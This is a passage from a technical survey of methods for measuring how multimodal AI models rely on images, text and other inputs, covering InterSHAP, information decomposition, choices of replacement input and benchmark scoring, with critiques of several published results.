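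For a dataset, they average each of the three terms over the examples before taking absolute values. With a perfect model that is certain whenever it knows the answer, the matching task gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0 + 0) = 100%, the colour task gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 33%, and the split task gives 0%.

Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial datasets of 20,000 examples. For a hand-written rule, the score was 0.0% when one input held the whole answer and 99.7% when the answer required both. They also trained small neural networks on these data, on data where both inputs held the same information, and on random data. The table compares the networks' InterSHAP scores with results from the other two methods, which are in points of F1, a measure similar to accuracy.

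| Where the answer is | InterSHAP | Loss under EMAP | *SHAPE* cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one input | 0.2% | 0 | 16.5 |
| Only in the combination | 98.0% | 43.5 | 27.6 |
| In both inputs | 38.6% | 1.8 | −47.1 |
| Nowhere (random data) | 57.8% | 0.6 | 15.1 |

Wenderoth and colleagues attribute *SHAPE*'s disagreement with the other methods to the way it fills in missing inputs. That may explain its score of 16.5 for data with the answer in one input, where cooperation should be zero. But the −47.1 is to be expected, because the network was doing the same kind of task as the colour task, which has an interaction of −50 points. *SHAPE*'s negative score shows that the inputs overlap, while InterSHAP's 38.6% could come from overlap or combination because its formula drops the sign.

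On the random data, the network combined its inputs in ways that didn't help it find the answer, yet InterSHAP still attributed more than half of the network's output to interaction. Wenderoth and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a developer may want to know about interactions that don't improve accuracy. But it also means that a higher score isn't necessarily better. For example, *MSCR* (2026) reports that its proposed training method raised InterSHAP in all three settings tested. That increase alone would be weak evidence that the model combines its inputs usefully, but the paper also compares predictions made from one input with predictions made from both.

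Averaging before dropping the signs has a drawback too, as it can hide interactions. If half of a dataset resembles the matching task and half the colour task, the interactions of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel out and InterSHAP is 0%, although every example has a strong interaction. Calculating the score for each example and then averaging gives 67%. The researchers prefer to average before dropping the signs for datasets, because errors from masking also cancel out, and they recommend per-example scores for studying individual cases.

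InterSHAP works with more than two modalities, but it only measures interactions between pairs. As the number of inputs rose from two to four, its score on data that required combining them fell from 98% to 64%. Wenderoth and colleagues point out that the datasets with more inputs needed less combining and that the networks learned them less well. The formula may also lower the score, because a perfect model gets only 75% when the answer depends on all three inputs and any two alone are useless, and 67% in the equivalent case with four.

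They then classified 7,132 blood-forming cells into four types from RNA and protein measurements. InterSHAP was at most 1.9%, and EMAP showed no loss. But for the two rarest types, which made up about 6% of the cells, the model's predictions depended largely on interactions. Averaging over the dataset hid this dependence, and it would barely show in the accuracy.

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) keeps the signs and calculates an interaction for every pair of an image patch and a word. The sign shows whether the patch and word reinforced each other, not whether the model's answer was correct. One model correctly answered "No" to "Are both dogs white?" although negative interactions outweighed positive ones. It wrongly answered "orange" when asked for the colour of a white bottle top, although positive interactions made up 62% of the total. With 128 sampled combinations, the calculation took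 70 seconds per example on a laptop.

### Interaction in a model of cancer survival

Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) applied the method to glioma, a type of brain tumour, in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*. Researchers often assume that models combining microscope slides with gene activity find patterns that neither shows alone. Swift and colleagues trained four model designs on data from 575 patients. They measured changes in the logarithm of predicted risk, because converting this to risk would multiply the inputs' effects together and create an interaction the model hadn't learned. The concordance index in the table is the chance that a model correctly orders two randomly chosen patients by survival time.

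| Design | Concordance index | Slides | Gene activity | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined inputs, simple network | 0.636 | 42.2% | 53.0% | 4.8% |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 43.2% | 53.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplied features | 0.819 | 36.8% | 59.5% | 3.7% |
| Gated weighting | 0.807 | 43.7% | 51.8% | 4.5% |

Even the design that multiplies features from the two inputs behaved almost additively. The study's main claim is that better models show equal or lower interaction, but the evidence is one poor model and three good ones that performed almost equally well. In a separate cross-validation, the simple network had an interaction of only 1.05%, so its interaction score varied more between procedures than the four designs differed in the table. The finding that all four designs are mostly additive is much more reliable than their ranking.

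The paper's printed formula for interaction differs from the one Wenderoth and colleagues use, and would give only 33% for a purely joint task. Since the paper reports 99.7% for an artificial task of that kind, the calculations probably followed the original formula. If they didn't, recalculating with the original would put the glioma interactions at roughly 5 to 10%, which is still small. The choice of replacement for a missing input made a larger difference. For the cross-attention model, interaction was 3.0% with average features, 3.5% with another patient's features and 12.1% with zeros. Swift and colleagues attribute the higher figure with zeros to their being unlike any real input.

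Low interaction doesn't establish that slides and genes are biologically independent. Separately trained encoders turned them into features, and Swift and colleagues acknowledge that these encoders may have removed any joint pattern before interaction was measured.

### Partial information decomposition

Interaction terms fold overlap and combination into one number, so the two can cancel out. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, measures them separately. It starts from mutual information, the amount by which knowing the inputs reduces uncertainty about the answer. One bit is enough to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The decomposition has four parts:

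total information = redundant + unique to image + unique to text + synergistic

*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) gives two identities that connect these parts to the experiments in earlier sections. An input supplied alone provides its redundant and unique information, so testing single inputs misses synergy. Removing that input while keeping the other loses its unique and synergistic information, so a removal test misses redundancy.

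The information provided by each input and by both together gives only three equations for four unknowns. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, settle the fourth with a definition from Bertschinger and colleagues. It considers every imaginary dataset in which each input keeps its relation to the answer but may appear with different partners. Writing *q* for such a dataset and I for mutual information,

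unique to image = smallest value, over all *q*, of I(image; answer, given text)

synergistic = actual I(both inputs; answer) − smallest value, over all *q*, of I(both inputs; answer)

The redundant part is what remains. For the three tasks at the start of this section, the definition gives these amounts in bits:

| Task | Redundant | Unique to image | Unique to text | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
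| Matching | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first two rows are what we would hope for. The third is strange, because each example in the split task has its answer in exactly one input. But the photograph and the caption each reveal the colour half the time, so in an imaginary dataset they could both reveal it on the same examples. Neither would then add anything to the other, so the smallest possible unique information is zero. It is also zero whenever two inputs have identical relations to the answer.

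The definition also differs from EMAP in that it counts use as joint when the answer needs information from both inputs, whereas EMAP counts it only when the model must do more than add a score from each. For the rule "answer yes only if both inputs are yes", the exact values under the definition are 0.31 bits of redundant information, 0.5 bits of synergistic information and no unique information. An additive model reproduces the rule perfectly, so EMAP shows no loss.

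### Estimates from datasets and models

Exact values are available only for small artificial problems. For real data, Liang and colleagues either group the inputs into clusters and solve the problem directly, or train neural networks to approximate the solution. On artificial data with 0.56 bits of synergy and no redundancy, the neural method estimated 0.15 bits of synergy and 0.11 bits of redundancy. The clustering method did little better. Both usually identified the largest component, so I would trust the estimates more for which component is largest than for exact amounts.

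On VQAv2, the estimates were 0.79 for redundant information, 0.87 for information unique to one input, 0 for information unique to the other, and 4.92 for synergy. Synergy made up 75% of the total, which fits a dataset designed to require both the question and the photograph. Liang and colleagues also decomposed the predictions of trained models. A modality's unique information correlated strongly (0.8) with the performance lost without that modality. Where unique information was near zero, the loss correlated with synergy (0.73) but not with redundancy (0.01), as the identities imply.

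An input's influence on a model is different from the information it carries about the correct answer. In 479 patients with lower-grade glioma, Liang and colleagues found almost no relevant information except 0.06 bits unique to genomic data. Swift and colleagues, most of whose patients had the same disease, found that slides accounted for about 40% of their models' output. Different features and patients may explain part of this difference, but a model can also respond to an input that carries little information about survival.

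Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) applied the decomposition to the answers of 26 vision-language models in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*. They ran each model once with both inputs, once with noise in place of the image, and once with noise in place of the text. Information unique to the image was consistently small. Synergy was high on the benchmarks MMBench and POPE. On Reefknot and the medical benchmark PMC-VQA, synergy was lower and information unique to the text was higher.

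These results count the question as part of the text, which favours synergy. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* by keeping the question in place and decomposing only the information from video and sound. In three models answering questions about music videos, unique information dominated even when the questions required both video and sound, and the models relied more on the video. Swapping the video or the sound between examples gave further evidence of this imbalance. Fang and colleagues also calculate contributions for single examples, but these can be negative, so they aren't strictly amounts of information.

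### A share that can be zero divided by zero

In November 2025, *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* turned the decomposition back into one share per modality:

image share = unique to image / (unique to image + unique to text)

The share is meant to separate a modality's own contribution from anything it shares or produces jointly. But the matching, colour and split tasks all have zero unique information, so the share is zero divided by zero in each case, and the paper gives no rule for this. In practice, estimates are rarely exactly zero, so the formula can return a normal-looking percentage calculated from two small errors.

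This probably happened in the paper's own tests. It generated an output by adding or multiplying two independent random numbers from the same distribution, and reported shares of about 50% each as confirmation that the score works. Each number has the same relation to the output, so the exact unique information is zero and the reported shares must come from approximation. (The score did favour the larger influence when one number had 10 or 100 times the weight of the other.)

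Other results also give reason for caution. Replacing the text with meaningless filler lowered the text share only from 57.4% to 52.3%, and adding noise to the image raised the image share. At least one printed example also doesn't fit the formula. For a question about a surfer, the paper lists unique values of 0.63 and 0.52 beside shares of 37% and 63%, but the formula gives 55% and 45%.

The paper describes its four models' text shares on VQAv2, which range from 54 to 61%, as balanced integration. These percentages exclude all redundancy and synergy. For the same dataset, Liang and colleagues estimate 0.87 of unique information for one input and none for the other, so the formula would give the first input a share of 100% based on 13% of the total information. Publishing all four components would at least show readers how little of the total the ratio covers.

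### What each method needs

The methods differ greatly in what they require from the tester and the model. The table assumes two modalities and *N* examples and leaves out repeated runs with different replacement inputs.

| Method | Needs correct answers | Needs from the model | Internal access | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SHAPE* | Yes | Final answers | No | 3*N* |
| EMAP | Only to compare accuracy | A score for each possible answer | No | *N*² |
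| InterSHAP | No | Output probabilities | No | 4*N* |
| Decomposition by Xiu and colleagues | No | Probabilities for listed answers, and internal features of both inputs | Yes | 3*N*, plus training an estimator |
| Share of unique information | No | Internal features of the inputs and output | Yes | *N*, plus clustering and fitting |

For 1,000 examples, *SHAPE* needs 3,000 runs, InterSHAP 4,000 and EMAP a million. InterSHAP needs a run for every combination of inputs, so each example takes eight runs with three modalities and 16 with four.

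SHAPE is the easiest to apply to a commercial model that returns only written answers, provided the tester has the correct answers and the model accepts blanked inputs. A tester can also use InterSHAP and EMAP if the provider returns probabilities or scores for all the answers under study. Calculating the two scores based on information decomposition requires access to the model's internal features.

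## What stands in for the missing input

Every score described so far compares a model's output when it has an input with its output when that input is missing. Testers differ in what they put in place of a missing image. They may leave a gap, or use a grey rectangle or an unrelated photograph, such as one of a bus. The same model may respond differently to each, so a reliance score always describes the model together with the replacement used.

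### Six ways to remove an image

Leaving the image out tests whether the model can answer from the text alone. It also imitates a failed upload. Some models can't run without an image, though. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares models with people on 960 visual questions, gave eight such models a plain grey image and the rest only text. Its accuracies without the image, which ranged from 49 to 60%, therefore come from two different tests.

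A black or grey image keeps the input in its usual format and tests whether the model uses the image at all, but the model may still treat the blank image as evidence. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model had to decide whether a picture supported a sentence, contradicted it or did neither. With black pictures it scored 36 to 37%, close to guessing, but its answers leaned towards "supported". It described scenes that weren't there, such as a man washing dishes, and cited them as evidence for the sentence.

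Blank images can also make reliance look smaller than it is. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* (De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) tested models that steer simulated drones and vehicles from camera images. As a check, it included a simple program that decided from the pixels. Blanking the image changed only 8% of the program's decisions, because most of the test frames were symmetric. The yellow banana has the same problem, because the model's default answer is already correct.

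Masking parts of an image tests which ones matter. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) blacked out objects in images and asked models whether those objects were present. On a benchmark called POPE, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" for 96% of the original images, 90% of those with only the object's pixels blacked out, and 74% of those with the whole rectangle around it blacked out. Blacking out only the object's pixels leaves its outline visible, so "yes" isn't an unreasonable answer. For example, a glove-shaped black patch on a baseball player's hand is decent evidence of a glove.

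Masking inside the model is even less thorough, because the remaining tokens may carry information about the deleted ones. When Lan and colleagues deleted three-quarters of the image's tokens, two of the models lost only about 3% of their accuracy.

A tester can also replace the model's internal representation of an input with an average over many examples, as the image-and-table benchmark VT-Bench does. This tests how the model responds when the input contains nothing specific to the example. But averages aren't neutral, since the average of a dangerously high and a dangerously low potassium reading can be healthy, and a model might then respond as if the patient were well. The average of many photographs' features may not match any possible photograph.

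Replacing an image with one from another example tests whether that particular image matters. De Curtò and colleagues replace a driving frame with either a different frame from the same scenario or a frame from another scenario, to distinguish reliance on the exact frame from reliance on the general scene. In *The Importance of Encoder Choice*, Koloiarov, Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues (2026) kept the image or the table of each test example fixed and drew the other at random 256 times, whereas Gat and colleagues made five exchanges. With more draws, the result depends less on which examples happen to be paired, but the combinations are no more natural.

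A generated alternative changes something specific and leaves the rest alone, so the tester often knows how the answer should change. Lan and colleagues had an image generator replace the object in question with an unrelated one, so the right answer became "no". Six models still answered "yes" for 27 to 63% of the altered images, though some of these errors may have occurred because the generator left traces of the old object. De Curtò and colleagues made a simpler change by flipping the road left to right. A model that uses the layout should then swap its "left" and "right" commands, but the best of six models did so only 13% of the time.

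### When replacements disagree

*Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) compares three replacements on a task about possessive words. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-3 | 65.7% | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |
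| Ovis2-4B | 2.3% | 7.0% | 31.2% |
| Ovis2-8B | 48.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o scored 44 points lower with an unrelated image than with none, presumably because the wrong image misled it. Llama-4-Scout and Ovis2-4B did best with the unrelated image, so no fixed correction can convert a score with an unrelated image into a score with no image, or the reverse. The zeros for Ovis2-8B look more like failures to give a usable answer than wrong choices.

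The replacement also affects how often a model declines to answer. Lan and colleagues added "unknown" to the possible answers. When they mixed the images with heavy noise, Gemma-12B chose "unknown" for 78% of questions and Qwen3-32B for 81%. With no image, neither model ever chose it, although a noisy image contains more information than a missing one.

Sometimes the choice of replacement matters less. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model given a corrupted image recovers the right answer when researchers restore its internal processing of the text. For questions about relations and locations, the model recovered the answer 95 to 97% of the time, whether the corrupted image was noise, plain black or plain white. For recognition questions, it did so 82% of the time with noise and 92% with plain black or plain white.

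In any of these comparisons, randomness in a model's answers can also look like reliance on an input. De Curtò and colleagues therefore sent each real image twice. One model's answers changed 79% of the time when the same image was sent again and 77% of the time when a blank replaced it, so the 77% is not evidence of heavy reliance on the image.

### Combinations the model never met

Statisticians have raised a more basic objection to exchanging inputs. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; a later version adds Zhou as an author) criticizes permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a table and measures how much worse a model's predictions become. The perceptual score applies the same idea to whole modalities. If one column records sex and another records pregnancy, shuffling one of them creates pregnant men. The model never saw such a case in training, so its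 prediction depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

One of Hooker and Mentch's simulations shows how this distorts a score. The output depended on only one of two closely correlated numbers. They trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 examples. Shuffling the irrelevant number often paired a high value of one number with a low value of the other, a combination almost absent from the training data. The trees then predicted averages from one end of the data or the other, so the forest's predictions changed and the irrelevant number was counted as important.

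In a larger simulation with ten inputs, random forests and neural networks ranked two correlated inputs above three others with the same true effect. Linear models ranked the inputs correctly. The distortion therefore occurs only when inputs are correlated and the model is flexible, which is usually the case in multimodal systems.

When a tester swaps the photograph that goes with "What color is the banana?" for another, most of the new photographs contain no banana. The drop in accuracy then reflects both the lost evidence and the model's reaction to a question that makes no sense. This is less of a problem in tasks where mismatches are normal, such as judging whether a caption fits a photograph. Half the pairs in that task are already mismatched, so a swap creates nothing unusual.

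Shapley values are open to the same objection. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that SHAP, which MM-SHAP builds on, also evaluates models on impossible data. A photograph with half its patches blacked out is hardly more natural than a photograph of a bus paired with a question about a banana.

### Replies to the objection

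One reply is that the forest in Hooker and Mentch's simulation does respond to the irrelevant number, so the score describes the model correctly even though it is wrong about the world. Chen and colleagues draw this distinction between being true to the data and being true to the model.

Hooker and Mentch recommend other methods, such as training a new model with the input removed or shuffled, which avoids testing a model on data unlike its training data. On bicycle rental data, temperature looked important when they shuffled it for an existing model but quite unimportant when they trained a new one. But retraining makes the test close to a unimodal baseline, which isn't evidence about the original model.

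Another option, conditional replacement, draws the new input only from values that could plausibly accompany the rest. For the banana question, these might be other photographs of bananas. Borgonovo and colleagues do this for tables by predicting each column from the others and shuffling only the prediction errors. After a rescaling step, the new rows provably follow the original distribution if the dependence between columns is a Gaussian copula. Photographs would need a generative model instead.

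Sarpong and Commey say statisticians disagree about which kind of replacement to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend setting the input independently of the others in almost all cases, because conditional replacement confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional replacement for risk management, because independent replacement can give correlated inputs implausibly large scores.

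Conditional replacement can give misleading scores on the colour task from the previous section, in which the photograph and caption always agree. Suppose a model reads only the caption. If the tester replaces the caption with one drawn to fit the photograph, the new caption names the same colour. The model's answer doesn't change, so the caption scores zero even though it is the only input the model uses. Shapley values calculated this way give half the credit to the photograph, which the model never uses.

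That is a serious fault in a measure of reliance, but not in every use. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) prefers conditional values for studying gene expression in blood cancer, where the aim is to learn about the disease.

How much the extrapolation matters depends partly on the amount of training data. In the simulations of *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025), models relied less on an irrelevant correlated input as the training data grew, so exchanges became less misleading. The paper still recommends conditional replacement for real datasets of limited size. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) extends its guarantees for conditional replacement to ordinary exchange only if the exchanged combinations could occur in the data.

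For multimodal models, swapping inputs between similar examples is a practical compromise. De Curtò and colleagues do a rough version of this with frames from the same scenario. Comparing the result with an unrestricted swap would give some idea of how much of the drop in accuracy comes from strange combinations of inputs.

### Silent and announced removal

A tester who removes an image without replacing it must still choose whether to tell the model that it is missing. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 both ways on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. In the silent condition, they kept the instruction to answer from an image. In the announced condition, they added that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess and the reason for it.

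Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt announced the removal. On the two biomedical benchmarks, accuracy was higher or about the same without the announcement in every question category. On MMMU-Pro, it was higher without the announcement in 23 subjects, lower in 5 and equal in 2. Subjects averaged fewer than 60 questions each, so a single subject's result means little. But if the announcement made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 5 would happen only about once in a thousand times.

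Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two modes, and that when it behaves as though an image exists, it picks up hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing openly. That may be right, but the extra instruction changed several things at once. Asking for a guess might make a model less careful, and asking for a reason might steer it towards answers that are easy to justify.

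Benchmark makers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess without it. If GPT-5.1 is typical, then whatever the explanation, this method misses some questions that a model can answer when it isn't told the image is missing.

The tester also needs a rule for scoring refusals in both conditions. Suppose a model without images declines 40 of 100 four-option questions and gets 24 of the other 60 right. Its accuracy is 24% if refusals count as wrong, 40% if the tester leaves them out, and 34% if each earns the quarter of a point expected from a guess. Asadi and colleagues used benchmark prompts that instruct the model to select exactly one answer, which discourages refusals but doesn't rule them out.

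As in the tests by Han and colleagues, refusals can be mistaken for reliance on the image. De Curtò and colleagues found that one model gave no usable command for 54 of 144 blank frames, compared with 1 of 144 real ones. The model's behaviour clearly depended on the image when they counted every output, but not when they counted only usable commands. The blank frames had affected whether the model gave a usable command, but not which command it gave. De Curtò and colleagues therefore run the test both with and without the unusable outputs.

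### Two replacements that agree

A result is more convincing when replacements for an input have different faults but lead to the same conclusion. In *NEPOOC-M*, Khatiwada (2026) tested models that detect misleading captions on news photographs from Nepal. One model combined an image network with a language model and scored about 94.6% on 228 test examples. Khatiwada then replaced each photograph with one from another example and, separately, with a black image. At most one of the 228 predictions changed in each of five training runs with different random starting points.

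A black image did not trigger a default answer, and a wrong photograph did not lead the model to a wrong answer, so it almost certainly ignores the photographs.

The benchmark's design explains why. Each photograph appears twice, once with an accurate caption and once with a misleading one, so the photograph alone gives no clue to the answer. The captions contain many clues, including their punctuation. About 98% of the accurate ones end in a full stop or its Nepali equivalent, compared with 11% of the misleading ones. When Khatiwada removed the punctuation and retrained the model, its score fell by 22 points, to 72.6%. A text-only model did about as well as the multimodal one, with or without punctuation.

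The two kinds of replacement agree most easily when a model ignores an input completely. When a model does respond to images, they can give very different results, as they did for GPT-4o.

### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

*Which Modality Decides?*, published in August 2026, uses the most elaborate replacement so far. Its method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution, generates inputs that stay close to the originals but change the model's prediction. It uses two diffusion models, which produce data by gradually removing noise or filling in masked text. One proposes edits to the image and the other to the text.

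The search favours edits that make the original prediction less likely. It accepts a pair only if the prediction changes and stays changed after several rounds of adding noise to the image and removing it. Among the accepted pairs, it favours those closest to the originals.

The tester then runs the classifier on four combinations of original and generated inputs. The score for each is the log-odds of the original prediction, which is "pneumonia" in this invented example. A positive score means the model gives that prediction a probability above 50%.

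| Image | Text | Log-odds of "pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3 |
| Original | Generated | 1.5 |
| Generated | Original | −1 |
| Generated | Generated | −2 |

Restoring one original input at a time gives an image term of 3.5 and a text term of 1, which leaves an interaction term of 0.5.

Each example in the first controlled test paired a coloured digit with a text record. The researchers trained one classifier to rely on the image and another to rely on the text, so they knew in advance which modality each one used. The method identified the right modality for all 100 inputs tested with each classifier, as did InterSHAP. MM-SHAP picked the right modality for 97% of inputs with the text-based classifier but only 28% with the image-based one, which is another reason to doubt the text shares it reports.

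The researchers then planted shortcuts, such as a small mark in the corner of a digit or a hospital's marker on a chest X-ray. To find predictions that followed these shortcuts, they compared each prediction's three terms with those of a reference group and ranked the most unusual predictions for human review. The AUROC, the chance that a random shortcut case ranks as more unusual than a random ordinary one, was 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for the X-rays.

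InterSHAP scored 0.985 and 1.000, so the generated inputs added almost nothing to detection. But they do show a reviewer what to look at. The edited regions overlapped closely with the planted image shortcuts (0.97 and 0.84 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), and removing the hospital's marker changed one prediction from "abnormal" to "normal".

When the researchers flagged predictions at or below the 10% typicality threshold, they caught every image shortcut and 74% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. But the X-ray test had only ten ordinary cases, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 26%.

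The ranking also depends on shortcuts being rare. If a model follows the same shortcut on most inputs, that behaviour counts as normal and isn't flagged. Unimodal collapse would go unnoticed for the same reason. Legitimate predictions can also be unusual, so flagged predictions still need to be inspected.

The method needs the model's probabilities but no access to its internals. The researchers used it through a commercial service on 47 dermatology cases, asking Qwen3.8 Omni Flash to choose among five diagnoses. The average text share rose from 30% for the shortest case descriptions to 53% for the longest, while the image share fell from 42% to 16%. This shift is plausible, but nobody knows the correct shares for these cases.

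Generated inputs don't fully answer the objection about strange data either. Two of the four combinations pair an original input with a generated one, and the method doesn't check that they fit together. An edited X-ray may show a healthy lung while the original report describes a diseased one. A different search could also find different edits, which could change the terms. Generation takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics card, or roughly 13 to 20 hours for a test set of 1,000.

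## Telling what a question requires from what a model uses

If a model's answers hardly change when a tester replaces its images, the model may underuse images or the test questions may not need them. The image score can be equally low in both cases, so telling them apart also requires measuring how much the questions depend on images.

### One ratio for the model and one for the data

*VT-Bench* reports both measurements alongside accuracy. Its prediction tasks pair an image with one row of a table, such as a photograph of a skin lesion with the patient's age and medical history. To find out what a model uses, the researchers replace its internal representation of the image, and then of the table, with the average over the training data. The changes in error give the modality contribution ratio:

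image contribution = Δ(image) / (|Δ(image)| + |Δ(table)|)

Here Δ is the error after the replacement minus the error with both inputs. For classification, the error is the share of wrong answers. For numerical predictions, it is the root-mean-square error, a typical distance between the prediction and the true value. A negative contribution means the model did better without the input.

To find out what the data offer, the researchers train models on one input only and compare the best of each kind:

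informativeness ratio = lowest error of an image-only model / lowest error of a table-only model

A ratio above 1 means that the table is more informative.

On the skin cancer dataset, four models designed for images and tables all have an image contribution of 0%. These zeros are less alarming given the informativeness ratio of 1.45, which comes from the best table-only model being 83.9% accurate and the best image-only model 57.8%. The models may still be neglecting useful images, since the photographs might correct some of the 16% of cases that the best table-only model gets wrong. The ratio compares how useful each input is alone, so it can't show whether one adds anything to the other. It would be 1 in the matching task from an earlier section, where a model needs both the photograph and the caption, and about 1 in the colour task, where either is enough.

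On two other datasets, some models rely mainly on the input that is less informative according to the ratio. One dataset is for predicting viewers' ratings of anime titles, and the other is for predicting a patient's respiratory rate from a chest X-ray and clinical measurements.

| Model | Anime: image / table contribution | Anime: error | Respiratory rate: image / table contribution | Respiratory rate: error |
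|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP | 13.6% / 86.4% | 0.541 | −87.7% / −12.3% | 9.66 |
| Max | 4.0% / 96.0% | 0.532 | −6.8% / −93.2% | 9.15 |
| Concat | −0.1% / 99.9% | 0.535 | −19.6% / −80.4% | 9.22 |
| DAFT | 17.3% / 82.7% | 0.598 | −11.1% / 88.9% | 9.04 |
| Qwen3-VL | 93.1% / 6.9% | 0.436 | 43.0% / 57.0% | 9.20 |
| Table-LLaVA | 98.4% / 1.6% | 0.463 | 4.2% / 95.8% | 13.95 |

For anime, the informativeness ratio is 1.74, so the table should matter more than the image. But the two general vision-language models, Qwen3-VL and Table-LLaVA, rely almost entirely on the image, and they have the lowest errors, below the best table-only model's 0.482. They may recognise an anime from its picture and recall how viewers rated it. The two image-only networks could hardly do that. The ratio reflects what those two networks could extract from the pictures, and a more capable model can extract more.

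For respiratory rate, the ratio is 0.53, so the image should matter more, yet DAFT relies on the table and does slightly better without the image. That ratio depends on the best image-only model, a vision transformer with an error of 4.19. The other image-only model, ResNet-50, has an error of 9.10, and using it instead would raise the ratio to 1.16, so the table would count as more informative. According to the paper, most models of DAFT's kind use ResNet-50 to process images, so DAFT may get little from the X-rays because its image network extracts little from them. A weak image network can therefore cause a low image score, as can a model that neglects the image or questions that don't require it, and a better image network might fix the problem.

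When the researchers replaced both inputs at once, the average error across the models rose to 19.24. Each input evidently carries useful information, even though the negative figures for TIP, Max and Concat make both look harmful. As with the captioned banana, replacing one input at a time doesn't reveal that information.

The published informativeness ratios for classification also don't follow the formula, which is a ratio of errors. They match the best table-only accuracy divided by the best image-only accuracy. On a dataset of car types, this is 98.3% / 87.9%, or the published 1.12, while the formula uses the error rates and gives 12.1 / 1.7, or about 7.1. For predicting heart attacks, the published 0.95 makes the two inputs look almost equally informative, while the formula gives 0.43 in favour of the image. The mistake doesn't change which input is rated more informative, but it makes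 large differences look small.

*VT-Bench* tested how much the contribution ratio depends on the replacement value. On three datasets, it replaced the average with all zeros, the lowest value in the training data or the median. The contributions kept their original signs only 63.4% of the time. For TIP's predictions of how long patients stay in hospital, the image contribution was 12.8% with the average, 71.0% with the median and 91.7% with zeros. *VT-Bench* describes its conclusions as reasonably stable, which is true of the broad finding that extra inputs often hurt performance but not of the figures for individual models.

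Another check computed the average from only part of the training data, and the paper reports that every sign stayed the same. But TIP's image contribution on a dataset of celebrity faces is −0.6% in that check and 79.6% in the main results, so the two sets of figures may come from different training runs.

The informativeness ratio was more stable. When the researchers replaced the best model's error with the average of the best two, the average of all, or the median, the ratio stayed on the same side of 1 in 78.8% of cases. For breast cancer, it moved from 0.95 to about 1.3 under all three alternatives, so even which input counts as more informative can depend on how one summarises the baselines.

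### Sorting questions one at a time

A ratio for a whole dataset doesn't show which of its questions need the image. Park, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Modality Bias in Video Question Answering Benchmarks*, scored individual questions about video clips with subtitles. The video scores 1 on a question if a model answers correctly with both inputs but not with the subtitles alone. It scores −1 if adding the video turns a right answer into a wrong one, and 0 if it makes no difference. The same rule, with the roles exchanged, gives the score for the subtitles. If both inputs score 1, the question needs both. If both score 0, either input alone may be enough, or the model may fail with any input, so one has to check the answers to tell these cases apart.

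Park and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as a stand-in for human judges, so a question that needs the video can look as though it doesn't if GPT-4 Turbo can't follow the video. Results from people avoid that problem. On TVQA, a set of questions about television shows, people answered 62.0% of questions correctly with the video alone, 73.0% with the subtitles alone and 89.4% with both. The dataset's creators took this as evidence that both inputs are necessary, while Park and colleagues suspect that many questions have the same information in each. These scores support the second reading for a good part of the dataset. If each question is either answerable from an input or not, at least 62 + 73 − 100 = 35% are answerable from either input alone, although lucky guesses account for some of these.

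In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use 14 models to reduce the dependence on any one. Their method, SRCoD, gives each model every question in four forms: the image, question text and answer options; the image and options; the question text and options; and the options alone.

To combine the results, they use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, so that a question doesn't look hard merely because weak candidates attempted it. In SRCoD the test-takers are models, and the log-odds of a right answer are a sum of up to four terms:

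log-odds = base term + image term + text term + joint term

The base term always applies. The image term applies when the model has the image, the text term when it has the text, and the joint term when it has both. Each term has the form *aθ* − *b*, where *θ* is the model's ability for that term, *a* is how strongly the question depends on that ability, and *b* is the question's difficulty.

Suppose that, for a model of average ability, the four terms for some question are −1.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 3. The chance of a right answer is then 25% with the options alone, 31% with the image added, 35% with the question text added and 94% with both. SRCoD turns these chances into four scores:

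- Redundant: the lower single-input chance minus the options-only chance, here 31 − 25 = 6 points.
- Visual: the image chance minus the higher of the text and options-only chances, here −4 points.
- Textual: the text chance minus the higher of the image and options-only chances, here 4 points.
- Synergistic: the chance with both inputs minus the higher single-input chance, here 59 points (94 − 35).

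The highest score determines the label, so this question is synergistic.

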